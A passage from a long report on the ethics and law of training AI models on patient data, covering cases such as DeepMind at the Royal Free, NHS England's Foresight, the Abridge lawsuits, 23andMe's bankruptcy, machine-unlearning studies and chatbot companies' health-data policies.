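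A firm's profit from Anna's notes does not in itself make her worse off, and companies make most of the drugs and software that patients rely on. But the worry about companies has some basis, because the case for using her notes rests partly on a duty to help other patients. If the Harlow Falls hospital gives its notes to a firm and then pays full price for the resulting model, patients have supplied the data and get little in return. A contract could deal with this by giving the hospital a lower price and forbidding other uses of the notes.

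The evidence on leaks supports the last premise most clearly, since Knolle and colleagues found that patients from small groups were often more exposed. Defenders of open use reply that people with unusual conditions have the most to gain from a model trained on cases of their disease. This is true of future patients with Wilson's disease, but the privacy risk falls on the patients whose records are used for training. They may be happy to accept that risk, which is a good reason to ask for their consent.

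A hospital could ask for specific consent to use notes about HIV, abortion or psychiatric care, and let patients opt out of the use of their other records. But a letter asking about HIV notes could itself expose the patient, as Aetna's envelopes did. The hospital could avoid this by sending every patient the same letter, with a box to exclude sensitive notes.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, agreed to let Google's AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to sudden kidney damage. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula and used no machine learning,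 so the dispute was about testing software on patients' records, not training a model.

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that the trust had not told patients enough about the test. The shortcomings breached at least four Data Protection Act principles, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017). The ICO also doubted that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. The regulator could have fined the trust up to £500,000, SecurityWeek reports, but instead required it to establish a legal basis for the project, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. It imposed nothing on DeepMind, because the law made the trust responsible for the data.

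The trust had treated the test as part of patients' own care, for which doctors can assume consent. Fiona Caldicott, then the government's adviser on patient confidentiality, disagreed and said that patients would not have expected it. Her view supports the premise that people share information for care. The ICO objected that patients didn't know enough about the test, which the trust could have fixed by telling them, without getting everyone's signature.

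Nobody showed that the test had harmed any particular patient. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, holding that a single claim could not cover people in such different circumstances.

### Foresight

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England. The data included more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The model stayed inside NHS England's secure computing environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

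In June 2025, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent family doctors, objected that they hadn't known NHS England was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research to train an AI model, Foresight. Data-use records at HDR UK, the health data institute that arranged the researchers' access, list the pandemic GP data among Foresight's sources. The two bodies asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review. NHS England maintained that patient privacy was "central to this project".

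In July, the campaign group medConfidential made more serious allegations to the ICO. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) claims that the project skipped reviews by two advisory panels, one of which represents GPs. NHS England says researchers got access after "rigorous approval processes" in which members of the public took part. The campaigners also read minutes from June 2025 as showing that NHS England ended the approval route Foresight had used. NHS England's advisory group then looked at other projects waiting on that route and didn't support most of them.

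NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as "currently paused". In the ICO's public log for September 2025, the entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows only that the ICO partly withheld its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. The entry contains no finding, so the claim that Foresight broke the law remains an allegation.

Foresight is close to the best case for training on patients' records without their consent. No one could have asked 57 million people individually, the model trained on coded events instead of notes, and nobody outside the secure environment could prompt it. The researchers also had a plausible benefit in mind. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes early interventions that might save lives.

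But England already had its national data opt-out, so letting people refuse was practicable. According to medConfidential, NHS England didn't apply the opt-out to the pandemic data because of an emergency exception, which the group accepts was legitimate for pandemic work. Whether the exception covered Foresight depends on Foresight's purpose. NHS England's page describes the aim as predicting health after the pandemic and lists wider uses as a future step, while the announcement referred to heart attacks and hospital admissions in general.

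In 2021 the NHS tried to start a general collection of GP records for planning and research, but dropped the plan within weeks after a public outcry. The emergency collection continued, and Foresight was trained on it.

### Weill Cornell

In the Royal Free and Foresight cases, the institutions approved the use of the data. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, staff or others whom it hasn't named put patients' information into AI tools for machine learning without the patients' permission and against its own privacy policies. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell discovered this on 6 September 2026 and disclosed it on 5 November. These are the institution's own findings, not a regulator's.

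The information had no names or addresses, but it included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, so it did not meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard. Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence of misuse. It suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted, though deletion would not change any model already trained on it.

An ethics board might well have granted a waiver for similar research, since radiologists often study old scans, but it would first have asked how the team planned to protect the identifiers. When researchers skip the board, patients lose the only people considering their interests. No consent form protects Anna from this, because every form relies on staff to follow it. In a related case in October, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an AI tool it had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts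 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*).

### The Abridge lawsuits

Parents of patients at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio are suing the hospital in federal court over its use of Abridge, a tool that records conversations between patients and clinicians and drafts the clinical notes. They allege that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital didn't properly get parents' consent for this. The parent who started the case claims not to have known that the tool was on. The family's care included mental health services.

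Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that Dayton Children’s told Health Exec it strongly disputes the allegations. He also reports that the case has class-action status, but courts usually decide this long after a suit begins, so the parents may only have asked for it. When the hospital announced its partnership with Abridge, it described the company as committed to patient privacy.

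Patients elsewhere have sued over the same tool, mostly about the recording itself:

| Defendant | What the patients allege |
|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare, San Diego (November 2025) | A clinic recorded a patient without consent, and he found out from his notes |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare, California (April 2026) | The organisations recorded and transcribed confidential conversations without consent |

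Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports that the Sharp complaint also alleges staff wrote down that patients had consented when they had not been asked. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* notes. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* covers the claims against the other two Californian organisations. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reports that a Pennsylvania suit relies on that state's wiretapping law. The claims in all of these suits are allegations.

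Consent to recording a visit should be separate from consent to training on the recording. A parent might let software draft the doctor's note but refuse to let the company keep the conversation to build its product. If the Dayton allegations are true, the case for training without asking is much weaker there than it was for Foresight. Asking is easy because the clinician and the family are in the same room, and the company would gain most directly from the training. The recordings are also harder to de-identify than coded events, because a voice can identify the speaker. For children's records, a parent decides for a child who may disagree ten years later.

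### What patients say they would accept

Surveys give some idea of what patients would accept, though most of the detailed ones predate today's language models. In 2013 David Grande and colleagues had 3,336 American adults rate hypothetical uses of their health information. The purpose accounted for about 64% of the influence on their answers, with research more acceptable than marketing, and who used the information accounted for about 33%. Whether it included genetic information about their own cancer risk accounted for only 3%, but that is an average over the public, most of whom don't have a condition like Anna's.

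People trust their own doctors much more than technology companies. In a 2018 survey by the investment firm Rock Health, 72% of Americans were willing to share health data with their physician and 11% with a technology company. The question was about sharing in general, so people may have pictured advertising rather than research. In a 2016 survey of British adults by the polling firm Ipsos MORI, 61% would rather commercial research on health data went ahead than lose its potential benefits, and 25% didn't share that preference. People seem less opposed to companies using their data when they see a benefit for patients.

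Patients also make distinctions when they have the chance. Researchers at two Californian hospitals offered 1,246 patients a list of items from their records and several kinds of recipient. Only 3.7% would share nothing, and 23.4% would share everything with any researcher. The rest chose among the items and recipients, and they were more willing to share with their own hospital than with a company. This supports letting patients exclude particular notes or uses, because a single yes or no would misrepresent nearly three-quarters of them.

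Few surveys give people time to think about the alternatives. In 2016, researchers in Manchester ran two citizens' juries of 17 people each, who heard from experts for three days before voting. Of the 34 jurors, 24 wanted records to be available for research unless a patient opted out, six wanted patients to opt in, three wanted no consent process at all, and one opposed the use. The group was small, but the arguments also support the majority's view for projects that benefit patients. However, the jurors were considering researchers who read records, and a model might also reproduce those records later.

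The number of refusals also depends on publicity. When newspapers reported the 2021 plan for GP records, more than a million people in England registered the national opt-out in about a month. The opt-out had been available for three years, but most of them presumably hadn't known about it.

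## Medical data that people volunteer

Some people volunteer medical data to researchers. Because they agreed to share it, the main objection to training on hospital notes does not apply, but other objections remain.

This section concerns people who contribute data about their own bodies. Researchers also use "crowdsourcing" to describe companies paying online workers small fees to label other people's data, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan.

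### How researchers build these collections

Google's Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) recruited people through search adverts, as Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*. From March 2023, adults in the United States who searched on a phone for terms such as "hives on skin" might see an invitation to contribute photographs. About 657,000 people saw an advert, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 completed a submission of one to three pictures. Questions about age, sex, race and symptoms were optional.

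Google told contributors that their pictures would go into an open dataset, warned them that someone might recognise them, and advised them not to post the same pictures elsewhere. Trained staff then blacked out faces, tattoos and landmarks. The team deleted the photographs' metadata, grouped ages into ten-year bands and dropped pictures that a reverse image search found online. After removing spam, duplicates and unsafe images, it released 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions. The licence forbids users to try to identify anyone.

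During the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams asked people to cough into their phones, hoping that software could detect the infection from the sound. COUGHVID, from the Swiss university EPFL, gathered more than 25,000 recordings through a web page, and four doctors labelled about 2,800 of them. Coswara, from the Indian Institute of Science, collected coughs, breathing, vowel sounds and counting from 2,635 people. The COUGHVID team made contributors' locations less precise before publication. Removing names does little to protect people recorded counting aloud, because their voices can identify them.

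openSNP, which three volunteers ran from 2011, let customers of DNA-testing companies publish their results and add traits about themselves. Greshake, Bayer and colleagues (2014), in *openSNP*, explain that researchers need large numbers of people to link a genetic difference to a trait. The site accepted data only as a donation to the public domain, according to *Open Humans*, a paper on a similar project. *Open sharing of genomic data*, a study of its users, found that they accepted that the site offered no protection of their privacy. Some used pseudonyms, while others gave their real names and even linked their social media profiles.

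UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and health information on 500,000 people, who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, according to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026). They gave broad consent to health research, including research by companies. The charity does not share names, addresses or NHS numbers, and researchers must apply for access to the other data. In 2025 one team used the records of about 400,000 participants to train Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases.

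### Who volunteers

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people, and 5.5% of them joined. Anna Fry and colleagues reported in 2017 that participants smoked less and lived in richer areas than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among participants was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. A model trained only on these participants would underestimate the average 72-year-old's risk of death by about half. It might still rank people correctly by risk, so a good AUROC wouldn't reveal the error.

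Accuracy can also differ between groups. In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues reported that scores predicting traits from DNA, built mainly on data from people of European ancestry, were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African ancestry. The American programme All of Us recruits people whom earlier studies left out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* that the programme's July 2026 release covers 747,000 people and 535,000 genomes, but that the programme is losing funding.

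SCIN reached people whom clinics miss. More than half of its contributors had noticed the problem within the past week, and rashes, infections and contact dermatitis made up over 70% of the collection. Most older collections consist largely of moles and tumours, which account for less than 5% of SCIN. But SCIN is skewed by sex and skin tone. Among the half of contributors who gave their details, two-thirds were women. Fewer than 1.5% of all contributors, or about 75 people, had skin in the three darkest shades of a ten-shade scale.

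That is probably too few to train a reliable model for dark skin. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested how well a model that others had trained on an older collection of skin images could distinguish malignant from benign growths. Its AUROC was 0.72 for light skin and 0.57 for dark skin. Further training on a more varied set of images closed the gap in the models they tested, so the remedy is to recruit more people with dark skin.

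Harry Coppock and colleagues analysed cough recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, of whom 23,514 had tested positive for Covid-19. Their software detected infection with an AUROC of 0.846. Many of the infected people had joined through the national testing service, which people mostly used when they felt ill, so the software could do well by recognising symptoms. When the team compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms and backgrounds, the AUROC fell to 0.619. A short symptom questionnaire detected infection better than the recordings did.

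### What a volunteer agrees to

SCIN's contributors knew that strangers would see their photographs. The team reports warning them about re-identification but mentions no warning that a model might retain the pictures, although the paper lists training generative models among the possible uses. This gap matters less for an open collection, because anyone can already download the photographs and a model that copies one reveals little new. It matters more when a contributor withdraws, or when someone uses the model without accepting the ban on identifying people.

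People who join a restricted collection agree to let approved researchers use their data, but a published model can expose that data to people who were never approved. In 2022 Walter Pinaya and colleagues trained an image generator on 31,740 brain scans from UK Biobank and put 100,000 artificial brain scans online. Dar and colleagues found heavy copying in generators trained on smaller collections, so copying should be rarer in this larger one. But if even 1% of the scans had reappeared, more than 300 people would be affected. They joined years before researchers showed that networks memorise their training data, so they can't have weighed the risk.

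#### Relatives

A mother who publishes her DNA also publishes about half of her son's, so she has reason to consult him first, which she would not need to do before publishing a photograph of her own rash.

In 2018 California police identified a serial murderer, the Golden State Killer, by searching GEDmatch, a site where people upload DNA results to find relatives. He had not uploaded his own DNA, but distant cousins had uploaded theirs. The people who uploaded the profiles did not expect to help criminal investigations, and the site's privacy statement did not mention the police, according to Boston College's *The Golden State Killer and the Privacy Risks of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*. The same method could help identify many other people. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated the same year that a search of a database of 1.28 million people would find a third cousin or closer relative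 for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

If every relative had a veto, almost nobody could take part in genetic research, since even a small family can include dozens of cousins. People also tell researchers about their parents' illnesses without asking the parents, and few people object to this. Anna's case for sharing is strong when the recipient studies thousands of genomes together and is not allowed to search for individuals. It is much weaker when she posts her genome under her own name, because her son then bears a risk that he did not choose and can't undo.

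#### Profit and payment

23andMe charged customers for a DNA test, and about 80% of them also agreed to let it use their data for research. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe in a deal to develop drugs from that data, but the customers got no share. openSNP's founders set out to give everyone data that only companies able to pay had been able to use.

Payment would make the exchange fairer, but it would not help Anna's son or improve her understanding of what a model might retain. Large payments would draw in people who need the money badly enough to ignore the risk. Small payments might improve the data, because they make it easier for people who would lose wages to take part. All of Us has paid participants $25 for the visit at which they give samples.

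### openSNP closes

On 10 April 2025, openSNP's founders shut the site and deleted everything on it, including about 7,500 genomes. They wrote in their closing statement (openSNP, 2025) that researchers and teachers had used the data only occasionally and that the police had made by far the most use of consumer DNA tests. They also cited the rise of authoritarian governments and the bankruptcy of 23andMe, the source of many members' files.

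Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, a founder of openSNP, explained the decision to close it in 404 Media's *Open Source Genetic Database Shuts Down to Protect Users From 'Authoritarian Governments'* (2025). He thought most members were probably not at particular risk, but he worried about minorities, since a government might one day look for genes it associated with sexual orientation. A start-up had once asked openSNP to help build a product to draw suspects' faces from their DNA, a technique he called "unreliable nonsense". He also admitted he had been naive to expect open genetic data to improve health very much.

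The founders reported no harm to any member and acted as a precaution. *Open Window* (Angrist, 2014) had welcomed the site but cited government and corporate surveillance as a reason for caution. The members' original agreement was as clear as any in medicine, but it became outdated because the people who might use the data had changed.

### 23andMe goes bankrupt

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. It held the genetic profiles of 15 million people, along with saliva samples, health reports and answers to surveys, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. HIPAA did not cover the company.

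Bankrupt companies regularly sell customer data. Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* points out that the law pushes them to get as much for their assets as possible. Since 2005, US courts have been able to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman to review such sales, and 23andMe agreed to one after first asking to choose its own representative. Guerrini and McGuire (2025) urged the ombudsman to examine whether the buyer would let the police search the genetic profiles.

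The drug company Regeneron agreed to buy 23andMe for $256 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former head, challenged the deal, and her non-profit, TTAM, won with a bid of $305 million, The Washington Times (2025) reports. That is about $20 per customer for the whole business, so a fee based on the market value of one person's data would be small. The court approved the sale on 27 June, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). TTAM promised to keep the existing rules on deleting data and opting out of research, according to the Utah Attorney General.

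Whittaker (2025) reports in *23andMe says 15% of customers asked to delete their genetic data* that 1.9 million customers had made that request by June. Deletion probably did less than many of them expected. According to the law firm White and Williams, the company told the court that it would exclude them from research that began more than 30 days later, which implies that studies already under way could keep using their data. IAPP's *US officials question 23andMe's ability to navigate data protection during bankruptcy* describes a congressional hearing at which one speaker noted that such a genetically diverse dataset could be used to train AI models.

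The data went to a founder who kept the old promises. A different buyer might have changed them, and customers could have done little except delete their accounts.

### UK Biobank data for sale

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The charity found three listings, one of which covered all 500,000 participants (Hallam, 2026, *UK*). Its oversight committee published its findings in June (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on a hospital's project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had done much the same.

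Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee admits, however, that outsiders had little chance to verify this account. UK Biobank banned the institutions, wrote to every participant and closed its online research platform. Few participants had asked to withdraw by the time of the report.

The committee's chair wrote that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", such as a rare occupation. Yet the data could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits, according to a minister's statement in Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. All of these are quasi-identifiers. The participants were born over roughly 400 months, so month of birth and sex divide them into about 800 groups of some 600 people. A stranger who knew only those two facts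 could not narrow the group further, but a colleague who also knew a participant's habits could do so quickly. The committee concedes that there is little hard evidence on how likely re-identification is, and it wants outside research on this.

Until 2024, researchers could download most of UK Biobank's data to their own computers. After that, most had to work on its online platform, but nobody checked the files they took out. UK Biobank now plans to check every export. A checker can easily spot a table of participants, but can't tell by looking at a model's parameters whether it has memorised some participants' data. Finding out would take the same extraction and membership tests that hospitals need.

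The breach supports Inoue's (2026) argument in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight must continue after researchers get access. In October an independent security firm confirmed that the platform met its requirements. In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for government approval to reopen the platform in stages, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

### Taking data back

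A donor who changes her mind faces two obstacles: other people's copies of her file, and models that have already learned from it.

Standard open licences can't be revoked, and a public-domain donation gives up control altogether. These terms mostly concern copyright, so a donor in Europe may still use data protection law against anyone who holds her file, but only if she knows who they are. In October 2020, researchers downloaded 5,790 genomes from openSNP, and they dropped six after users withdrew their files, according to *A survey of direct-to-consumer genotype data, and quality control tool (GenomePrep)*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology then offered a combined copy for download. Now that openSNP has shut down, nobody can check that copy against a current list of withdrawals.

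#### Retraining without the record

Deleting a patient's file does not change a model already trained on it, because the model's parameters do not refer back to the file. The only sure way to remove the patient's influence is to delete the records and retrain the model from the start. Hospitals are unlikely to retrain a large model each time a patient withdraws.

In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their votes for each prediction. With 20 equal shards, Anna's records are in only one, so if she withdraws, the developer retrains one model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. The developer can also save each model at several stages of training and restart from the last version saved before her data was used.

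The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If *k* people chosen at random withdraw, the average number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ):

| People withdrawing at once | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

A wave of withdrawals like the one at 23andMe would affect every shard. The method also makes rare diseases harder to learn. If the data include one patient with Wilson's disease, only one of the 20 models is trained on that case, and the other 19 can outvote it. Running 20 large language models for every answer would also be expensive.

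#### Approximate unlearning

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the training process by changing the parameters to increase the model's error on the deleted records.

Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, tested four methods for making a trained model forget particular patients. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports, taught it to answer questions about each patient, and then tried to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients. They scored both the forgetting and the model's answers about the remaining patients from 0 to 1. Two methods kept the model useful, with scores above 0.9 on factual questions about the remaining patients, but scored below 0.15 for forgetting. A third scored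 above 0.9 for forgetting only because the model had broken down and was repeating the same tokens. The fourth also broke the model once the share of patients to forget reached 20%.

Forgetting worked better when all the patients had the same disease, but results were worse for other patients. After the two gentler methods removed the largest group of cancer patients, the score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37. Davoudi and colleagues warn that a hospital relying on these methods to honour deletion requests would have a false sense of compliance.

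The study used one base model, and three of the methods changed only one layer of it. Even the smallest test removed 441 patients, far more than a single request would. The forgetting score also improves with any wrong answer, but a model that had never seen Anna's note would still answer some questions about her correctly from general medical knowledge.

Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, used a fairer standard, a model retrained without the deleted records. They trained small language models to recognise ten common diagnoses in 30,257 records from MIMIC-III. These are the F1 scores of one model after they removed 128 records:

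| Model | New patients | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the 128 records | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent while training on the other records | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed the model. The team judged SCRUB, which trains the model to move away from its old answers on the deleted records and keep them on the rest, the best method overall. But the SCRUB model scored slightly higher on the deleted records than the original had, so the table shows no sign that it forgot them. Combining gradient ascent with training on the other records gave a result much closer to retraining. These differences are small, though, and the retrained model scored 0.63 on new patients in another of the team's tests.

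A membership test's accuracy was within two percentage points of chance even on the original model, before any unlearning. A hospital in that position can honestly say that nobody is likely to detect the patient's record, but it can't use the test to show that the unlearning worked.

#### The right to erasure

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground to keep it. An organisation that made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the request. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. Researchers may refuse a request if erasure would make their work impossible or seriously impair it.

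The article on erasure does not mention trained models, so a donor's rights over a model depend on whether it still contains her personal data. If an image generator can reproduce Anna's scan, she has a good argument that the developer must retrain or withdraw the model. A developer that can show the model is anonymous by the EDPB's test only has to delete her file.

American law gives people limited rights to have their medical data deleted. HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital to correct a record but not to erase it. Several states require genetic testing companies to delete a customer's data on request, and California also makes them destroy the sample within 30 days after the customer withdraws consent. These laws don't specify what should happen to a model already trained on the data.

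## Medical data taken from apps, chatbots and public posts

People who send photographs to Google's skin collection know that researchers will use them. Developers also get a great deal of health data from people who shared it for other reasons, such as tracking a menstrual cycle, understanding a test result or asking strangers for advice. HIPAA rarely covers this data.

### A period tracker and a crisis line

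By 2021, more than 100 million people had used Flo, an app for recording periods, sex and pregnancy. Its developers had included code from Facebook, Google and other companies that reported what users did in the app. The code sent a message for each event the developers chose to log, and they gave the events revealing names. When a woman entered the week of her pregnancy, Facebook received an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", along with her phone's advertising identifier.

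Flo had promised to keep users' health information private, and it stopped sharing it only after The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice in February 2019. The FTC alleged that Flo had put no limits on what the recipients did with the data. Under a 2021 settlement, Flo must get users' consent before it shares such information. Google later agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to settle a class action, and in August 2025 a California jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had violated the state's law against eavesdropping.

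Companies want such events mostly for advertising, and the systems that choose adverts are also trained models. They can't reproduce a woman's record, but the adverts they choose can reveal what is in it, for instance when adverts for prams appear on a tablet she shares with her family.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, runs a helpline where volunteers counsel people by text message. It trained software on its own conversations to decide whom to answer first, and found that texters who mentioned ibuprofen were much more likely to need an ambulance than those who used the word "suicide". In 2018 the charity launched a company, Loris, which used the conversations, with names removed, to build software that coaches customer-service staff. The charity owned part of Loris, and danah boyd, a researcher on its board, later said the board had hoped the income would help pay for the helpline.

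Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing texters' data with Loris. The charity responded that texters had agreed to this because an automatic reply had sent them a link to its terms of service. The terms were about 50 paragraphs long, and many of the texters were in acute distress. Within days, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

Unlike Flo, Crisis Text Line had disclosed what it was doing, and nobody showed that an outsider had identified a texter. But people in a crisis can't be expected to weigh a long legal document before asking for help. The argument that patients owe something to other patients supports using their messages for software that spots the most urgent ones, because it helps later texters in the same situation, but it doesn't support using them for customer-service software.

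### What chatbot companies do with health questions

Companies usually apply different training rules to medical information that users paste into an ordinary chat and information that a chatbot retrieves from their connected medical records. For example, someone who wants a blood sugar result explained can paste it into the chat or connect their records so that the chatbot can look it up.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, including any health details and files users shared, and some offered no way to opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats. These findings are tentative because the policies often left out essential information. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least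 six documents.

OpenAI has changed its rules for connected health records twice in 2026. In January it gave a limited group of users a separate health space and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* not to train its foundation models on conversations there. In July it opened the feature to all adult users in the United States and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it would not train on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's general setting. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, dropped that exclusion:

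| What Anna does | January 2026 | July 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects her records | No training on them | No training on them | No training on them |
| Chats about the connected records | No training | No training, whatever her setting | OpenAI may train on the chat if her setting allows |
| Pastes a result into an ordinary chat | Depends on her setting | Depends on her setting | Depends on her setting |

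The change in the middle row matters because the chatbot's answers repeat what is in the records. If Anna asks about her drugs, ChatGPT might answer that her HIV tablet can raise the level of metformin in her blood. OpenAI doesn't train on the synced drug list, but it may now train on that answer, which contains her diagnosis. OpenAI says such conversations help make ChatGPT a better health assistant. Users can switch training off at any time. OpenAI doesn't specify in the notice whether the new rule applies to conversations that people had under the July promise.

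The January version had a different weakness, which was that it protected only conversations held in the app's health space. Among people who had access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that space. According to OpenAI's help page from the same period, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, nothing from the health space passed into ordinary chats. But a user who asked about a recipe for diabetics in an ordinary chat did not have the health space's protection.

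When a user disconnects their health records from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already quoted from the records stays in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations.

In *About Copilot Health*, Microsoft promises not to train on anything users share in its health space, which it offers in preview to American subscribers. It stores those conversations separately from ordinary Copilot chats, for 18 months by default, and doesn't store connected records there. These protections don't apply to health questions asked in ordinary Copilot.

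Anthropic's rule depends on whether a chat uses a connection to health records, not on the space where the chat takes place. In *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude*, Anthropic promises never to train on chats that use HealthEx, a service that fetches patients' records. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* separately allows it to use health data "in an aggregated form" to improve its services, without defining the phrase. If Anna pastes in her result without using HealthEx, the general rule applies. Since 2025 Anthropic may train on consumer chats if the user allows it, and it then keeps them for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. When Anthropic asked existing users to choose, the switch was already set to allow training.

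All of these are the companies' own promises. OpenAI and Microsoft point out that HIPAA doesn't apply to their health products, and outsiders can't test what a chatbot has retained because they don't have the private chats.

### Scans for Grok

On 29 October 2024, Elon Musk invited people to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. His post had 39.3 million views by the next day, according to AuntMinnie's *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok*. Some users got useful answers, but others caught bad mistakes, such as Grok mistaking a benign breast cyst for testicles, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X*. Musk repeated the invitation in January 2026.

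Rogelberg reports that Musk said the images would be used to train Grok. In the post, Musk predicted that Grok would become "extremely good" and asked users where it needed work, which implies training without stating it. But X's privacy policy stated that the company did not aim to collect health data, according to The Star's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their health data. X users obliged* (2024), so a user who read both the post and the policy could not have known what X would do with a scan.

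Bradley Malin, who studies medical data at Vanderbilt University, uses the term "information altruism" for sharing scans in the hope of improving medicine. Those who knew the risks made a choice that others should respect. But as the health-technology executive Ryan Tarzy warned, scans often have the patient's name or hospital number printed on them, and a patient may not notice it in a corner of the image.

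A scan posted from a named account also puts that person's other scans at risk. An attacker could use the X-ray that Anna posted under her name to look for her in collections from which hospitals had removed patients' names.

### Patient photographs in LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, published a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. A program had collected the addresses and descriptions of images on web pages and kept those where a model scored the description as a match for the image, and nobody looked at most of the images.

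That September, an artist known as Lapine searched the collection and found photographs of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013 while treating her for a genetic condition. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor had died in 2018, and she suspected the pictures had left his practice's control after that. Ars Technica, which reported the case, found thousands of similar patient photographs in the collection.

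An engineer at LAION answered that the best remedy was to ask the website hosting a picture to take it down, because LAION distributed only links. Removing a picture would stop its link from working, but Lapine would first have had to find every site with a copy.

### Pathology slides from Twitter

Pathologists diagnose disease by looking at thin slices of stained tissue, and many post interesting slides online to teach one another. Zhi Huang and colleagues at Stanford collected such posts for OpenPath, a set of 208,414 images with descriptions, which they published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023:

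| Source | Pairs of image and text |
|---|---|
| Tweets with pathology hashtags | 116,504 |
| Popular replies to those tweets | 59,869 |
| Pathology images in LAION | 32,041 |

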